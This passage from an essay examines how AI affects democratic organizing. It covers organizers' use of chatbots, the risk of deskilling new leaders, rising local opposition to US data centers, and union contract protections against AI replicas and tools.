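Chenoweth brought organizers, researchers and technologists together at Harvard in December 2024 and again a year later to discuss such uses. *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop* includes a postscript to the first meeting, in which Chenoweth observes that governments and companies had adopted AI faster than movements had, perhaps because many activists didn't know what it could do for them.

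At the later meeting, the participants agreed that AI can't replace personal relationships, but disagreed about whether it would strengthen or weaken them overall. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports that some organizers had used chatbots to contact supporters. Many supporters responded well even when they knew they weren't talking to a person, perhaps because the chatbot, unlike a mass email, could reply to what they had written. A chatbot can also check whether people carried out their plans to take part. In Hong Kong, students followed through on such plans far more often when many classmates had been paid to march the year before. It would be worth testing whether reminders from a chatbot can have a similar effect.

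The participants also disagreed about what happens when AI takes over routine work. Experienced organizers could use the time they save to meet people. But beginners may need to do dull tasks, such as keeping lists and arranging meetings, before they can run a campaign. Tufekci makes a similar argument about the months of preparation for the 1963 March on Washington. A group could therefore become more productive this year and have fewer capable leaders in ten years. These views come from people with organizing experience, and nobody has yet tested them by comparing groups that use AI with groups that don't.

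AI might also give everyone more free time, but that alone may not lead people to take part in civic life. In the early 1930s, researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the main factory had closed and left most families without work. The villagers had far more spare time, but they borrowed fewer library books and were less active in clubs and politics. They had also lost their income and daily routine, so the study is a poor guide to what people would do with more leisure and a secure income.

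### Local opposition to data centers

Opposition to data centers is the clearest sign that AI can provoke organizing. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, with groups in 49 states.

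This growth is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the argument that AI leaves people unable to organize. Hundreds of groups appeared in three months in a country where many older associations had shrunk. They also found leverage that doesn't depend on their members' labor, because a developer needs land, electricity, water and usually a permit from local officials whom residents can vote out.

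There are reasons for some caution about these figures. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a company that sells information about AI, and its totals combine canceled projects with delayed ones that developers may still build. The number of groups also doesn't show how many members they have or how many grew out of existing associations. Data Center Watch notes that statewide organizations and advocacy groups have joined the local ones, so some of the new groups probably had experienced help.

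Data centers are also unusually easy to organize against. A proposed building has an address and a hearing date, and the people who object to its noise or its effect on their electricity bills live near one another. An office worker whose employer gradually stops hiring has no hearing to attend. Many residents oppose the building more than AI itself, and a developer who loses in one county can try another. It is too early to tell whether the opposition groups will last once their local projects are decided.

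### Union contracts on AI

Long-established unions have confronted AI at work. Video game performers in the actors' union SAG-AFTRA were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI, and approved a new contract the next month. It requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of their voice or movements. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, which stops companies from using their replicas to produce new material.

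That clause directly addresses the loss of strike leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe. However, a company might eventually create convincing characters without copying any particular performer, and it would then not need anyone's consent.

Unions can also enforce such terms after winning them. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the news company Politico had broken its contract with its journalists by introducing AI tools without the notice and human oversight it had promised. The journalists had a union to bring the case, but nine out of ten American employees don't belong to one.
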